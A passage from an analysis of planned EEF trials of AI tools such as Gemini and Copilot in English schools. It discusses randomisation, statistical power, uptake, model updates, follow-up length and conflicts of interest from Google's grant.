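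A third trial will have the same kind of comparison group. In the EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, the Behavioural Insights Team will randomly give some subject departments in colleges a short guide to Copilot from February 2027. The other departments will plan as usual, using AI if they like, and get the guide in June. Teachers in both groups may well use Copilot, so the trial tests the guide more than the software. Each college gets £100 if its teachers don't pass the guide on to other departments, because a treatment can easily spread between groups in one building.

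### How long results take

The ChatGPT results came out about five months after the summer term ended. The Aila results took longer, appearing at least nine months after the trial ended in December 2025. NFER had planned a follow-up survey for March 2026 (NFER, *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*).

If the new trials finish in July 2027, their results would come in December 2027 on the ChatGPT trial's timetable, or in spring 2028 or later on the Aila trial's. The EEF is aiming for first findings in 2027, which looks achievable for a trial of a single revision session but tight for any trial that runs until the end of the summer term. The government wants its AI tutoring tools in schools by the end of 2027, so the results will probably come too late to affect whether companies build those tools, but early enough to influence how schools use them.

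### How small an effect could the trials detect?

The answer depends mostly on whether the teams randomise schools or pupils, and the EEF hasn't announced which. The EEF's earlier ChatGPT trial randomised whole schools, according to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, and its Copilot trial will randomise departments.

The calculation below is only an illustration. When researchers randomise whole schools to two equal arms, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

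smallest effect = 2.8 × √(4 × (1 − R²) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n) ÷ J)

Here *J* is the number of schools, *n* is the number of pupils tested in each, ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, and R² is the share that pupils' earlier scores explain. The 2.8 comes from the usual standards for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose each school tests 50 pupils, 15% of the variation lies between schools, and earlier scores explain half the variation both between and within schools. With 51 schools, the part under the square root is 4 × 0.5 × 0.167 ÷ 51, or about 0.0065. Its square root is 0.081, and multiplying that by 2.8 gives 0.23 SD.

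If researchers instead randomise pupils within each school, both arms contain pupils from the same schools, so differences between schools cancel out. The lone ρ disappears from the formula, leaving only (1 − ρ) ÷ n inside the bracket. This makes an enormous difference:

| Trial, if it recruits every school it wants | Randomising schools | Randomising pupils within schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths homework (51 schools) | 0.23 SD | 0.07 SD |
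| Science revision (63 schools, comparing two of three arms) | 0.25 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Biology (20 schools) | 0.36 SD | 0.12 SD |

The Leeds team could therefore detect a much smaller effect by randomising pupils in 20 schools than Verian could by randomising 51 whole schools. The figure of 0.36 SD is slightly optimistic, because the multiplier should be a little above 2.8 with so few schools. Testing more pupils in each school hardly helps if the teams randomise schools. Doubling the number from 50 to 100 pupils per school would only reduce Verian's figure from 0.23 to 0.22 SD.

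Most effects in education are smaller than this. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, looked at 141 trials commissioned by the EEF and a similar American body. The average effect was 0.06 SD, and the average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. If Verian randomises 51 schools, its trial would have an interval about as wide and about a one in nine chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. A reliable test would need more than 700 schools.

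Such a trial can also mislead people when it finds an effect. Verian's estimate would have to be at least 0.16 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, any significant estimate of a benefit would be more than two and a half times the true effect.

The science and biology trials have a better chance of detecting an effect, because their tests will probably closely match what pupils have just studied. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish experiment lowered exam scores by about 0.2 SD, and the American undergraduates with AI gained 0.27 SD on an immediate test. The Behavioural Insights Team would easily detect effects of that size if it randomised pupils, but could miss them if it randomised schools.

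The drawback of randomising pupils is that those in different arms can share what the chatbot told them. A teacher could limit this in one supervised session by putting the groups in different rooms, but it would be harder to limit over six weeks of homework. On these figures, randomising pupils still looks well worthwhile for the science and biology trials.

All of this depends on the teams recruiting enough schools. The EEF gives the numbers as "up to" 51, 63 and 20 schools, and warns in its recruitment guidance that a small sample makes a trial less sensitive and may lead to its cancellation. *Pilot guidance* (2023), advice on testing programmes before a full trial, gives two other common reasons why education trials find nothing or produce results that are hard to interpret: the programme was based on little evidence, or schools didn't carry it out as planned. The AI trials draw on plenty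 of psychology, so the bigger worry is whether schools will carry out the programmes as planned.

### Use in both groups

Low uptake in the AI arm and outside use in the comparison arm both shrink the measured effect. If AI has the same effect on everyone who uses it, then:

measured effect = effect of using AI × (share using it in the AI arm − share using it in the comparison arm)

If using AI raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations (SD), and 60% of the AI arm and 20% of the comparison arm use it, the trial would measure an effect of 0.08 SD. A trial that randomised whole schools would need about 400 schools to detect that effect reliably.

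The two groups won't use AI in the same way, since comparison pupils at home are more likely to use a chatbot's standard mode. Verian will need to know how many of them do.

The trials with teachers suggest that pupils' use of Gemini will also fall over time. The teachers had volunteered and had a good reason to save time, yet they used both tools less as the weeks went by. Teenagers who get extra questions from a chatbot have less reason to persist. Verian should therefore report use week by week, because a six-week average could hide a pattern in which most pupils tried Gemini twice and then stopped.

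### Models that change

Google and Microsoft can update their software during a trial, as Google did in Sierra Leone, and will almost certainly update it before the results come out. Courtney Allison of EdReports, the non-profit in Apfel's article, said that behind-the-scenes updates make it hard for schools to be sure a product works.

If the AI model is updated during a trial, the result mixes the effects of the old and new versions. The teams could record which model pupils used on each date, but they couldn't easily separate the effects afterwards. The comparison would still be fair, because chance decided which pupils got AI.

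How quickly the results go out of date depends on why AI helps or harms learning. If pupils learn less because the chatbot makes mistakes, a better model will fix the problem, and a result from 2027 will soon be useless. But the result could hold for years if pupils learn less because they skip the practice, since a better model won't change that. The teams could investigate the cause by reading pupils' conversations with the chatbot.

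### A few weeks of use

The longest follow-up the EEF has announced is about three weeks, and a short trial can miss benefits as well as harm. In *AI in Education*, the maths company Eedi says that its platform showed no positive results for a year, so a six-month study would have made it look ineffective. Eedi has an interest in explaining away poor early results, and some of the pattern could be due to chance. Still, pupils and teachers may well need more than six weeks to learn how to use a new tool.

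The EEF could follow pupils for longer at little cost. The Year 10 pupils will take their GCSEs in summer 2028 and the Year 9 pupils in summer 2029, so researchers could compare grades between the arms. But one revision session is very unlikely to change a GCSE grade, and six weeks of homework probably wouldn't change it by much. The comparison would also get weaker every month, because pupils in every arm could use AI as soon as the trial ended.

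To learn how years of AI use affect pupils, researchers would have to vary something that lasts for years. For example, a group of schools could agree to a random draw to decide which of them lock their chatbots in guided mode until the GCSEs. Every pupil would still have AI, which is more realistic than keeping half of them away from it. The trial would take two or more years, and pupils could still use another chatbot at home, but it would come closer than any of the current trials to answering Leaton Gray's question.

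### Google's grant to the EEF

Google.org's $2.4m (£1.8m) grant to the Education Endowment Foundation will pay for a free, open-source tool that advises teachers on using technology and AI. The EEF will base the advice on trials from around the world and promote the tool through its 32 Research Schools and a network covering 20 countries. The grant is worth less than 1% of the £302m the government has committed to the EEF.

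But the tool could present the results of the Gemini trials to teachers. If Guided Learning did badly, the EEF would have to say so in a product that Google's philanthropic arm had paid for. Nothing suggests that the EEF would soften such a result, but it should explain how it will prevent this. Its announcement of the grant doesn't mention any safeguards.

The trials themselves are better protected against bias. Verian and the Behavioural Insights Team will test Gemini, whereas Google's own staff led the work in Sierra Leone. The published study plans will make an unwelcome outcome harder to hide, and the EEF has a record of publishing disappointing results.

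The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) said in its call that an independent advisory board "may" support each study and help to deal with conflicts of interest. The EEF and the research team would choose the board's members together. Because two of the trials may use Gemini, the EEF should make a board compulsory for both. It should also disclose any help that Google or Microsoft gives the teams, such as technical support or access to pupils' conversations, and mention the grant in the reports.
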